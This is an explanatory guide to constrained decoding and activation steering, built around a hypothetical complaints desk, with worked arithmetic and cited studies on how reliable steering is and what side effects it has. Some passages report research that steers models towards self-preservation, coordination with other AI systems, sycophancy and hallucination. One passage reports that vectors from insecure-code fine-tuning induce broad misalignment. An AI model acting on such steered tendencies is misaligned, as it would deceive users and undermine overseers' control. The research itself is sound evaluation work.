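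Writing a draft first makes the model assign a higher probability to the tokens the format permits. For the smallest model on MATH-500, the average probability on permitted tokens rose from 0.46 to 0.82, so the mask had less to change. But some of the benefit comes from generating more text. With no shared token limit for the draft and final output, drafting raised the MATH-500 score of the model with 1.5 billion weights from 15.0 to 38.2 per cent. When the two had to share 600 tokens, the model scored 17.4 per cent with drafting and 14.0 per cent with masking alone.

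Converting a draft can also introduce errors. In the four models Reddy and colleagues examined, between 16 and 27 per cent of correct drafts led to a wrong final answer. When they tested a small reasoning model with the mask applied only to its answer, accuracy fell from 63.2 to 51.2 per cent. According to the proof, accuracy can't fall if the reasoning is the same and the schema permits the correct answer as the model would write it, so at least one of those conditions must have failed. The desk should therefore test the masked step even when the model reasons freely beforehand.

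### Correcting the effect of the mask

Other methods try to undo the distortion in the AB and CD example. Grammar-aligned decoding multiplies each token's probability by the estimated chance that the model will go on to produce a valid output. A gets 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and C gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. After rescaling, these become 14 and 86 per cent, the same as with resampling. Real outputs have too many possible continuations to calculate the chance exactly, so the software estimates it from samples.

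D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick helped develop this method in 2024. In later work with Lee, they argue that such methods can recover little, because masking lowers scores by only 1.6 points beyond the drop caused by requesting the format. But a small loss from masking doesn't rule out a large gain from reweighting. In the example, if CD is the correct answer, masking produces it 40 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for one unmasked attempt and 86 per cent with the right weighting.

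Sequential Monte Carlo is another way to approximate the right weighting. The software generates several outputs in parallel and weights each by how much probability the mask left. It then copies the outputs with high weights and drops those with low ones. In the example, about 60 of 100 partial outputs start with A and get a weight of 0.1 each, while the other 40 start with C and get 0.9 each. The two groups' total weights are 6 and 36, which again gives 14 and 86 per cent.

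Tuccio and colleagues tested a version with ten parallel outputs and added checks for each task, using a Llama model with 1 billion weights. They compared it with ordinary masking and with beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial outputs. Scores are out of 100:

| Method | Generation cost | Finding names in text | Translating English into sign-language notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, top token | 1× | 43.4 | 33.9 |
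| Beam search, three candidates | about 3× | 58.6 | 38.0 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | about 10× | 57.8 | 23.6 |
| Training under the grammar | 1×, plus training | 57.7 | 55.4 |

The last row is the paper's own method. The model writes several outputs under the grammar, and a frozen copy scores each one on how probable it is given the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from it. Reinforcement learning then trains a LoRA correction to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. The method needs no labelled examples, and it scored an average of 9.8 points higher than ordinary masking across three tasks and three model sizes. The desk would have to repeat the training whenever its grammar changed, for instance to add a category.

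### Large models that reason before they answer

For a large model, the complexity of the format may matter more than the mask. Fan used a JSON prompt of 1,774 characters that asked for the known values, the approach and a check of every step. On the difficult mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.7 per cent with this prompt and 89.3 per cent in free text. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points with the JSON prompt, largely because it reached its token limit, but only 8 with a prompt that asked for the same content in prose. Lee and colleagues used a simpler format with fields for reasoning and an answer. Haiku 4.5 did slightly better with that format than in free text, even with the JSON schema enforced.

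Stronger models can still lose accuracy on problems near the limit of their ability. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent when Fan asked for JSON, a difference of seven problems out of 133.

When a model reasons in a separate phase before answering, the mask can apply to the answer alone, so it doesn't affect the reasoning. In the open models that Lee and colleagues tested, thinking first almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on reasoning tasks. A short record from a large reasoning model should therefore lose little or no accuracy if the grammar permits the correct answer and the token limit leaves room for the reasoning. The evidence for this is partly indirect, because Nguyen and colleagues kept thinking mode off throughout, and Lee and colleagues kept it off in their reasoning tests of commercial models.

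Thinking before answering doesn't protect the quality of a model's prose. Asking Qwen3-32B to write in LaTeX, a typesetting format, lowered its writing score by 6.8 points without thinking and 8.4 points with it. The loss was similar when the markup was removed before judging, so the writing itself was worse. When the model wrote in plain text and formatted the result in a second request, the loss without thinking shrank to 0.5 points. This is another reason for the desk to generate its replies to customers as plain text, separately from the record.

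## Building a steering vector and choosing its strength

A grammar can't set the tone of the complaints desk's replies, but a steering vector might. Building and applying one takes five steps:

1. Collect contrastive pairs, such as a formal and an informal reply to the same complaint.
2. Run each reply through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations of the formal replies and those of the informal replies, then subtract the second average from the first. The result is the steering vector.
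4. Multiply the vector by the steering strength.
5. While the model writes a new reply, add the result to its activations at the same layer, at chosen token positions.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the formal replies average (3, 1) and the informal ones (1, 2). The steering vector is

v = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1).

At a strength of 0.5, an activation of (2, 1) becomes

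(2, 1) + 0.5 × (2, −1) = (3, 0.5).

The change is (1, −0.5), which is half as long as the activation itself.

The dot product, which multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, measures how far an activation lies along the vector. It is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5 for the formal average and 0 for the informal average. Steering moves the activation in the example from 3 to 5.5, past the formal average. An activation at the informal average would need a strength of 1 to reach the formal average. A strength that suits a chatty reply can therefore be too much for one that was already fairly formal.

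### Choosing the pairs and the token positions

The vector contains every consistent difference between the two sets of examples. If the desk's formal replies are also longer, or refuse refunds more often, the vector will also push the model towards longer replies or more refused refunds. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that this can happen even when the model represents the target behaviour as a clean direction, because models store many features in overlapping directions and a limited dataset may not separate them.

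In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues kept this problem small by using multiple-choice questions. The two versions of each question differed only in the last token, which was the letter of either the answer that showed the behaviour or the opposite answer. The researchers recorded the activations at that token. The target answer has to appear under "A" and "B" about equally often, because activations also differ between the two letters and the vector would otherwise partly represent a letter.

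The desk's pairs would be whole replies, so the desk has to choose which tokens' activations to record. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) used the last token of each free-text response, where the model has access to everything before it. The desk could instead average over all the tokens, which would make the result depend less on how the reply ends.

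*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector as subtracting one set's average from the other's. Pairs are still useful because they ensure that both sets cover the same complaints.

Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt. At the desk, this would leave the activations for the complaint unchanged but affect every token of the reply.

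### Six ways to find a direction

Subtracting averages is the most common way to obtain a steering vector, but there are others:

| Method | What it needs | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt pair | Two short texts | Takes seconds to try |
| Averaged pairs | Dozens or hundreds of pairs | Reduces the influence of any one example |
| Principal component | Examples, with or without labels | Can find a direction in unlabelled data |
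| Probe weights | Labelled examples, not necessarily paired | Also detects the behaviour |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | An autoencoder trained for the model, and labels for its features | Covers thousands of concepts at once |
| Vector trained by gradient | Example responses or a reward, and access to gradients | Is trained directly on the model's output |

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, 2023) used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They padded the prompts to the same number of tokens, subtracted their activations position by position, and added the scaled difference to the activations of a new prompt. Steered this way, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful". A vector made from two texts also contains any other differences between them, and Panickssery and colleagues report that the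 method didn't work consistently across behaviours.

Contrastive activation addition averages over hundreds of prompt pairs. Building a vector this way for Llama 2 7B takes less than five minutes on one graphics card because the method only runs the model forwards.

Im and Li prove that the average difference is the best vector in one particular sense. If h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the two members of a pair, it minimises

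the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²,

which is the squared distance between each shifted negative example and its positive partner. The proof covers distances between activations and doesn't guarantee better text.

They also compared methods on seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B, using the same layer for each. With the average difference, the model gave the target answer a mean probability of 71 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for probe weights and 53 per cent for principal components. Part of this lead may come from the vectors' lengths. The multiplier could go up to 3 for every method, but the principal components, which had a length of 1, and the probe vectors were both shorter than the average difference, so some may never have reached their best strength. In free-form answers, the average difference had the largest effect on four behaviours and probe weights on the other three.

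The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most. Suppose three pairs have differences of (2, −1), (2, 3) and (2, −5). Their average is (2, −1). Only the second number varies, so the first principal component is (0, 1), which leaves out the 2 that all three differences share. Principal components work better when the behaviour is the main source of variation in the examples.

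A probe is a simple classifier trained to tell positive activations from negative ones. It computes a weighted sum of an activation's numbers, and the weights can serve as a steering vector. The desk could also use the probe to estimate how formal a reply is without a judge.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction d and a level z, which shows how active it is. To steer, the software fixes one feature's level at a chosen value α. With the formulas in Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, this changes the activation h to

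h + (α − z) · d.

The method therefore adds an ordinary steering vector, scaled down when the feature is already active. The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so someone has to work out what each one represents. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a separate strength for each feature. On posts from several of the site's forums, the selected features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in an earlier benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe feature steering as "controlled damage" that makes the model less useful in production.

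A feature that becomes active when the model reads about a topic won't necessarily make it write about that topic. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) therefore scores features by how much they raise the probability of related output tokens, and reports that selecting high-scoring features improved steering by a factor of two to three. Jørgensen and Hansen found only a modest benefit from the same score, perhaps because they had already used their labels to exclude most of the unsuitable features.

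The last method trains the vector in the same way as a soft prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that adds the vector at every token and adjusts it to make the example responses more probable. The paper also introduces ReFT-r1, which trains one vector to detect a concept and steer towards it, using 144 examples per concept. It was the only vector method in their tests that was competitive with fine-tuning. In the 2026 comparison by Yang and colleagues, trained interventions also tended to balance target effect and side effects better than vectors calculated directly from activations.

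The desk could start with averaged pairs, which are cheap and have few settings, and train a vector only if the results fall short.

### When a behaviour is not a direction

All six methods assume that a behaviour corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. Ostermann and colleagues rely on a weaker version for steering, which requires only that the structure be approximately linear, and stable and widespread enough for interventions to work.

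The assumption fails if the right direction depends on the input. Making an apology formal might require a different change from making repair instructions formal, and one average vector could suit neither. *MetaSteer* (2026) addresses this by computing an intervention from the context instead of using a fixed vector.

It also fails if a concept follows a curve. Suppose a model arranged the months in a circle. A straight line from January to July would pass through the middle, where no month lies, and the model might produce nonsense there. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which studies image generators, increasing the strength of a straight vector left an attribute unchanged at first, then made it jump to the target. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports smooth transitions when steering followed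 the curve. If formality behaved like the image attributes, the desk could get chatty or stiff replies but nothing in between.

A vector can steer a behaviour without being the model's own representation of it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compared vectors built from average differences with vectors built from principal components. For sentiment in a Llama model, the two pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54) but had statistically equivalent effects. Two vectors with almost no effect would also count as equivalent, so this result is better evidence against a unique direction when each vector clearly changes the output.

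The desk can first check the vector on pairs it didn't use to build it. If the dot products of formal and informal replies with the vector overlap heavily, the vector doesn't distinguish the two styles well. Even if they separate well, adding the vector may not make replies formal, so the desk also has to test it on generated text.

### What a strength number means

A strength of 2 can be a slight push in one model and a destructive one in another. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested strengths up to 5,000 in a Gemma model but only up to 500 in a Qwen model, whose activations were smaller at the chosen layer. A more comparable figure is

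relative strength = |α| × length of v / typical length of an activation at that layer.

In the two-dimensional example, the relative strength is 0.5 if (2, 1) is typical.

Even relative strength doesn't fully determine a vector's effect. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied vectors added just before the model computes its logits. A vector that raises every logit by the same amount changes no probabilities, while another of the same length may change which token is most likely. They therefore train vectors to increase a reward and penalize them for how much they change the token probabilities rather than for their length.

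*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that the likelihood of a behaviour follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases. In its model, each unit of strength adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the behaviour. If a reply has a 50 per cent chance of being formal and each unit adds 1 to the log-odds, the first three units raise that chance to 73, 88 and then 95 per cent. The third unit adds only 7 percentage points but disturbs the activations as much as the first, so the best strength is often well below the one with the largest effect on the behaviour.

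### A procedure for choosing the layer and strength

A model with 32 layers and eight possible strengths has 256 settings, so the desk again needs test messages that played no part in the choice. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, published in November 2026, uses separate data to build the vector, choose the setting and test it:

1. Build a vector at every layer from the first set of pairs, which ranged from 204 to 900 pairs depending on the behaviour.
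2. On a second set, try every layer at strengths of −1 and 1. Take the layer where these differ most and the four on either side, and test them at strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. Keep the layer with the largest combined gains in both directions.
3. At that layer, measure how each strength affects accuracy on three benchmarks of general knowledge, science and common sense. Reject a strength if the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval shows a loss greater than the limit on any of them.
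4. Choose the remaining strength with the largest target effect. Zero is always allowed, so the procedure can recommend no steering.
5. Freeze the vector, layer and strength, then test them on new behaviour examples and new benchmark questions. A failed test doesn't lead to another choice.

Raj used four models with 7 to 8 billion weights each: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The seven behaviours were sycophancy (agreeing with the user), refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, favouring self-preservation, preferring immediate rewards and coordinating with other AI systems. Raj steered each behaviour in both directions, which gave 56 cases for each limit on capability loss.

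The best layers were 11 to 16 of 32 in the Llama and Mistral models, and 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. The desk should therefore scan the layers of its own model instead of copying a layer number from a study of a different one.

To pass the final test, a setting had to move the behaviour in the intended direction and stay within the capability limit, both with statistical confidence:

| Limit on capability loss | Cases with a nonzero strength | Passed both checks | Share of nonzero settings |
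|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

Steering changed the probability of the target answer almost as much on the test data (an average of 12.4 points) as on the data used to choose the strength (12.5 points). At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 nonzero settings still changed the behaviour on the test data, but only 9 stayed within the limit.

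Some of those failures may be statistical noise. Suppose steering makes 2 per cent of correct answers wrong and corrects the same number of wrong ones, so accuracy doesn't change. With 1,500 questions, the confidence interval would extend about 1 point either way, and the setting would fail a 1-point limit about half the time. Pass rates are higher at 3 and 5 points partly because the final test uses the same, looser limit.

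The desk can use the same procedure with its own measures, such as the accuracy of the refund information in its replies. If steering changes the verdict on one message in ten, equally often for better and for worse, the desk needs more than 400 messages to estimate the net effect to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence.

The limit protects performance only on the benchmarks the desk measures. At Raj's 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, which was not among the three protected benchmarks, fell by an average of 10.2 points.

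### Checking that the direction matters

Any large enough change to a model's activations will alter its output. To find out whether the direction itself mattered, Raj compared each of the 109 distinct nonzero settings with three kinds of control, using 20 vectors of each kind:

- random directions of the same length as the steering vector
- vectors built from the same pairs after randomly swapping the positive and negative labels
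- random directions scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did

The real vectors had an average effect of 12.4 points on the test data, while the controls' average effects were between −1.1 and 1.4 points in every model. Individual shuffled vectors sometimes did much better than these averages, and the real vector clearly beat them in only 72.5 per cent of settings. This is a demanding comparison because a shuffled vector can keep part of the original direction by chance.

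The desk can easily copy the second control because it requires no new data. If vectors built from shuffled labels make replies as formal as the real vector does, the desk has no good evidence that its pairs captured formality.

### From multiple choice to free text

Raj chose the layers and strengths with multiple-choice questions, and they worked less reliably when the models wrote full answers. For three behaviours, a judge model rated answers to 24 prompts per behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. The table shows the averages over the four models at the 3-point limit:

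| Behaviour | Steered to reduce it | No steering | Steered to increase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering changed only sycophancy as intended in both directions. It could reduce refusals but not increase them, and hallucinations became slightly more common whichever way Raj steered. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings, so the small differences are uncertain.

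Llama 3.1 was also still writing after 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when Raj steered it away from refusing, and on 5 of 24 when he steered it towards hallucination. A multiple-choice test can't detect this because the model produces only one letter. The desk should therefore choose its strength using complete replies and count those that reach the token limit.

With free text, one can also generate passages at several strengths and then choose among them. Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, made a Llama model with 3 billion weights continue a Joseph Conrad sea story while the intensity of the storm followed a planned curve. At each step, the model wrote one passage under each of eight settings, and the researchers used a probe to select the passage closest to the target intensity. The probe's scores correlated with the plan at 0.96, compared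 with 0.80 when the researchers fixed the setting for each target in advance. The 0.96 is partly circular because the same probe selected and scored the passages. But one of the researchers, the artist who had planned the curve, also rated a sample without knowing the targets, and those ratings correlated with the plan at 0.88. At the desk, this method would require generating several replies for every customer.

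### Signs of too much strength

Entesari and colleagues use the term "oversteering" for pushing activations so far from those the model normally produces that its output deteriorates. Wei and colleagues give examples. In one passage, the word "sailors" repeats until the sentence breaks down. In another, the story drifts from Conrad's ship to new characters under twin moons. Elsewhere, the model stops narrating and gives a crisis helpline number.

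The model was continuing its own text for hundreds of passages, which caused faults even without steering. A judge flagged 50 per cent of passages without steering and 65 per cent with a fixed setting for each target. Faulty text also led to more faulty text, as the judge accepted 82 per cent of continuations after ten clean passages but only 28 per cent after ten faulty ones. Faults have less room to build up in a short reply than in an endless story, so the desk should include its longest replies in the test.

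Extreme strengths may produce no readable answer. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B at 16 layers at once. At a strength of 3, one response began with the same marker four times, and strong steering could also leave responses nearly empty. On questions with two options, *Playing Devil's Advocate* treats a fall to about 50 per cent as a possible sign of damage, because the model may be choosing at random.

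A score for the target behaviour may not reveal these failures. Wei and colleagues point out that their probe could rate a broken passage as a perfect storm, so they first removed settings that a judge had scored as incoherent. The desk's formality score has the same weakness. A reply that repeats "Dear Sir" twenty times would score as formal because it contains no contractions or exclamation marks. The desk should raise the strength in small steps, score relevance and fluency separately, and read some replies at each step.

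## How often steering vectors fail and what else they change

A vector that makes the complaints desk's replies more formal on average can still make some of them less formal. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) published the first systematic study of this problem, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built vectors from averaged pairs for 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a model's personality or attitudes, and tested the vectors on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B.

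For each question, they subtracted the logit of the opposite answer from the logit of the target answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line to the seven results. A positive slope means the vector makes the target answer more likely, as intended, while a negative slope means it makes that answer less likely.

Slopes varied widely within every dataset. In many of the less steerable datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes. Sometimes the questions formed two clusters, and steering moved one of them the wrong way.

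### How an average hides reversals

Suppose a vector raises the logit difference by 2 on six of the desk's messages and lowers it by 1 on the other four. The average change is

(6 × 2 − 4 × 1) / 10 = +0.8,

which looks like a success even though 40 per cent of the messages moved the wrong way. If the effects grow in proportion to strength, doubling it raises the average to 1.6 but also doubles the damage to those four. Another vector could raise all ten messages by 0.8 and have the same average with no reversals.

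A reversal doesn't always change the answer. If the logit difference falls from 5 to 4, the model will still almost always choose the target answer. A vector that only adds noise would move about half the messages each way, so a share of reversals near 50 per cent can mean either that the vector is useless or that it works strongly in both directions. The sizes of the individual changes distinguish the two cases.

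Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to irrelevant features of the questions. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was option A and others when it was option B, even though the training data contained both equally often. The desk should check its own results for similar patterns, for instance by comparing long complaints with short ones.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training examples would help. They used 36 of these datasets with Llama 2 7B and wrote the training examples in seven ways, using different combinations of an instruction, five worked examples and an answer already filled in. All seven had the intended effect on average, and none was clearly best. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29 to 43 per cent of test questions, depending on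 the type of prompt. That share varied much more across datasets, from 3 to 50 per cent.

The seven types of prompt produced quite different vectors for the same behaviour. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Even so, the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer whichever type of prompt was used. If the desk's formality vector is unreliable, rewriting the examples in another format probably won't fix it.

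### Two signs that a behaviour is steerable

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a vector will work. The first is agreement among the pairs. If d(i) is the difference in activations for pair i, and the steering vector v is the average of these differences, then

agreement = average over all pairs of cosine(d(i), v).

Here are two behaviours with two pairs each:

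| Behaviour | Differences | Average | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | (2, 1) and (2, −1) | (2, 0) | 0.89 |
| Tact | (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2) | (0.5, 0) | 0.24 |

The individual differences are about equally long, but those for tact mostly cancel out when averaged, leaving a vector whose direction matches neither pair's difference. In Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a typical difference was about twice as long as the averaged vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable.

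The second property is how well the positive and negative examples separate along the vector. Project every activation onto the line through the two group averages. If m₊ and m₋ are the averages on that line and s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations, then

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2).

Suppose the formal replies average 5 and the informal ones 0. If the standard deviation is 1 in both groups, d′ is 5, and adding 5 to every informal activation puts nearly all of them close to the formal average. If the standard deviation is 5, d′ is 1, and after the same addition many activations are still well below the formal average while others are far above it. If the values also follow a bell curve, 31 per cent of the informal replies in this second case are on the formal side of the midpoint before any steering.

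*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends these results to six newer models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Its measure of separation is a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. This ratio correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model, and agreement among the pairs correlated almost as strongly.

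To find out why, the researchers generated artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how close the computed vector was to that direction, and almost no relation to how much the features overlapped. A low ratio may therefore mean that averaging has failed to find the right direction. The results for real models are only correlations, though, and they all come from multiple-choice questions.

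Making the example pairs agree more closely is not enough alone to improve a steering vector. In Braun's thesis, adding an instruction to the examples made the differences within pairs so uniform that ten pairs gave almost the same vector as the full set. Without the instruction, most datasets needed about 150 pairs for a stable vector. The vectors made from more uniform differences steered no better, so agreement is useful mainly for comparing behaviours whose examples have the same format.

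Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such relationship in free text. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of public figures. The gap between positive and negative examples was almost uncorrelated (−0.045) with how strongly the steered answers showed the behaviour. They measured the gap without adjusting for the spread within each group, which may explain some of the disagreement. They also steered every behaviour at the same layer. Still, a good d′ on multiple-choice data is weak evidence that a vector will work on the desk's letters, though a poor d′ is a better reason to stop early.

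When the answer is a single token, the desk can check more directly whether steering is likely to work. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the model's final output matrix to activations from earlier layers and counted how often the correct token already ranked first. Across 24 pairs of concepts, the best score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. In Gemma-2-2B, steering factual answers had no effect at the middle layer, a common default, but worked at a late layer where this score was above zero. The desk could use this check for a one-token category, but not for tone.

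### An early study of side effects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested 29 sparse-autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet, all related to social bias or political ideology, at steering strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on general knowledge questions changed little for any of the features between −5 and 5, but dropped sharply outside that range.

Even within the usable range, steering had some unexpected effects. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased the model's gender bias score by 10 per cent and its age bias score by 13 per cent. A feature for opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration more than a feature for immigration did. But a feature for "multiple perspectives" lowered bias scores in all nine categories without reducing accuracy on the bias test.

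The study covered 29 features out of millions and used multiple-choice questions. It also applied steering while the model read the user's question, which may have changed how the model understood the question.

### Sixty-seven behaviours at once

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues measured side effects on a much larger scale. They built vectors for 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, thoroughness and refusal, in each of three models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built to change.

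For each vector, they first found the range of strengths that didn't produce broken text. They then generated 20 answers to each of 96 prompts, four at each of five strengths, and a judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours. They put the results in a table called the cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Each cell is the slope of the measured behaviour's score against steering strength, averaged over the prompts.

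Between 33 and 50 per cent of the cells showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range, and the largest exceeded one point. Some vectors had far fewer side effects than others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed nine.

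About 64 per cent of the variation in the matrix followed a single pattern, from long, explanatory answers with plenty of initiative to short ones. The desk should therefore check early whether its formality vector also changes the length of replies.

Many effects were asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering either one significantly changed the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of cases.

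This asymmetry undermines the common practice of predicting side effects from how closely two steering vectors align. The cosine similarity of A and B is the same as that of B and A, so it can't predict opposite effects. It explained at most 19 per cent of the variation, and the best adjusted version explained 23 per cent. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also did not predict its effect on refusals, so a low similarity doesn't show that a vector is safe.

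The judge is a weak point in this study. A second model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the judge's, but blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of the 15 main behaviours.

### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict the matrix from ordinary, unsteered text. Their method has two parts:

- a probe r for each behaviour, which estimates the judge's score from the activations at a later layer
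- a matrix W, which estimates the activations at that later layer from those at the steering layer

If v is the steering vector, the predicted side effect is the dot product of Wv and r.

Suppose the desk's formality vector is (1, 0) and its probe for warmth is (0.2, 1). Comparing the two directly gives 0.2, which suggests slightly warmer replies. But if the layers in between turn the vector into (0.8, −0.6), the forecast is

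0.8 × 0.2 + (−0.6) × 1 = −0.44,

which suggests colder ones. Because the method represents the steered behaviour by a vector and the measured behaviour by a probe, it can give different answers for A on B and B on A.

The forecasts were useful but far from exact. Their rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. When the researchers measured the matrix twice with different prompts, the two versions correlated at 0.79 to 0.91, so the forecasts could have been considerably better. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68 to 78 per cent of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50 to 58 per cent of the time.

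The method was worse at predicting the size of effects. It was easier to find the largest ones by looking at which behaviours changed most under other vectors, but someone has to have measured those vectors first. A forecast could help the desk decide what to test, but the desk would still need to run the tests.

### Changes that affect safety

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) compared five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They steered the models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less social bias, then measured the effect on other safety-related behaviours and on reasoning.

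Reasoning changed by less than 2 percentage points on average. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as agreeing too readily with the user or prolonging a conversation, and in moral and political judgements. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. The desk's model could therefore do as well as before on a reasoning benchmark and still have become more willing to accept a customer's false claim about the warranty.

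Averages can also hide large side effects. The study summarises side effects by squaring the change on each test, averaging the squares and taking the square root. If nine tests don't change and a tenth gets worse by 20 points, the summary is only 6.3 points, so the desk should read the individual results.

Two precautions reduced the side effects. One was to reject any setting that greatly changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. The other was conditional steering, which applies the vector only when a prompt resembles those the vector is meant for. This usually gave a better balance between target effect and side effects, but it worked poorly for social bias because ordinary prompts triggered it too often.

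A vector from a narrow source can also have broad effects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* took vectors from models fine-tuned on flawed data in one field, such as insecure code. Adding these vectors to the original model led to harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The effect appeared in several model families but varied greatly with model size and layer. It grew with steering strength at first, then declined because the strongest settings made the text incoherent.

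The desk's formality pairs contain nothing comparable, so these results are weak evidence of how likely its vector is to cause harm. But a vector with a harmless aim can still make a model easier to misuse. The same paper cites 2026 work by Xiong and colleagues in which this happened with vectors for following format instructions and for refusing fewer innocent requests.

### Entangled concepts or general disturbance

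Side effects have two main explanations. One is that behaviours share directions in the model's activations, so a vector for one behaviour also carries part of another. The other is oversteering, in which any large change to the activations can do damage, whatever its direction.

The cross-effect matrix supports the first explanation. Random vectors changed the judge's scores by only about 0.007 points, while the typical significant effect of a real vector was about 30 times as large. The effects also followed a few shared patterns, which damage from noise probably would not produce. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that the vectors for some personality traits are correlated, and that forcing them to be at right angles made steering much weaker, which suggests that the shared part contributes to the steering effect. Raj found that the similarity between two behaviours'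 vectors only modestly predicted their effects on each other.

Siu and colleagues also suspect that overlapping features cause the side effects, but they call this a hypothesis because nobody has isolated the overlapping parts and shown that they are the cause.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) gives the second explanation. It assumes that normal activations lie close to a limited region of the space, and that the model decodes activations less reliably the further steering moves them from that region. Results at high steering strengths in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) fit this account. A random direction lowered the measured share of social events in stories by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. However, the learned direction had much larger effects, and the study tried only one random direction.

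Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the direction of an activation from its length. In seven models, a classifier could recognise concepts such as sentiment from the direction alone, but did little better than chance from the length alone. They then turned activations strongly towards a concept and varied only the length. A modest increase in length reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the intended effect. Some of the damage must therefore come from how the software applies a vector, regardless of the concept.

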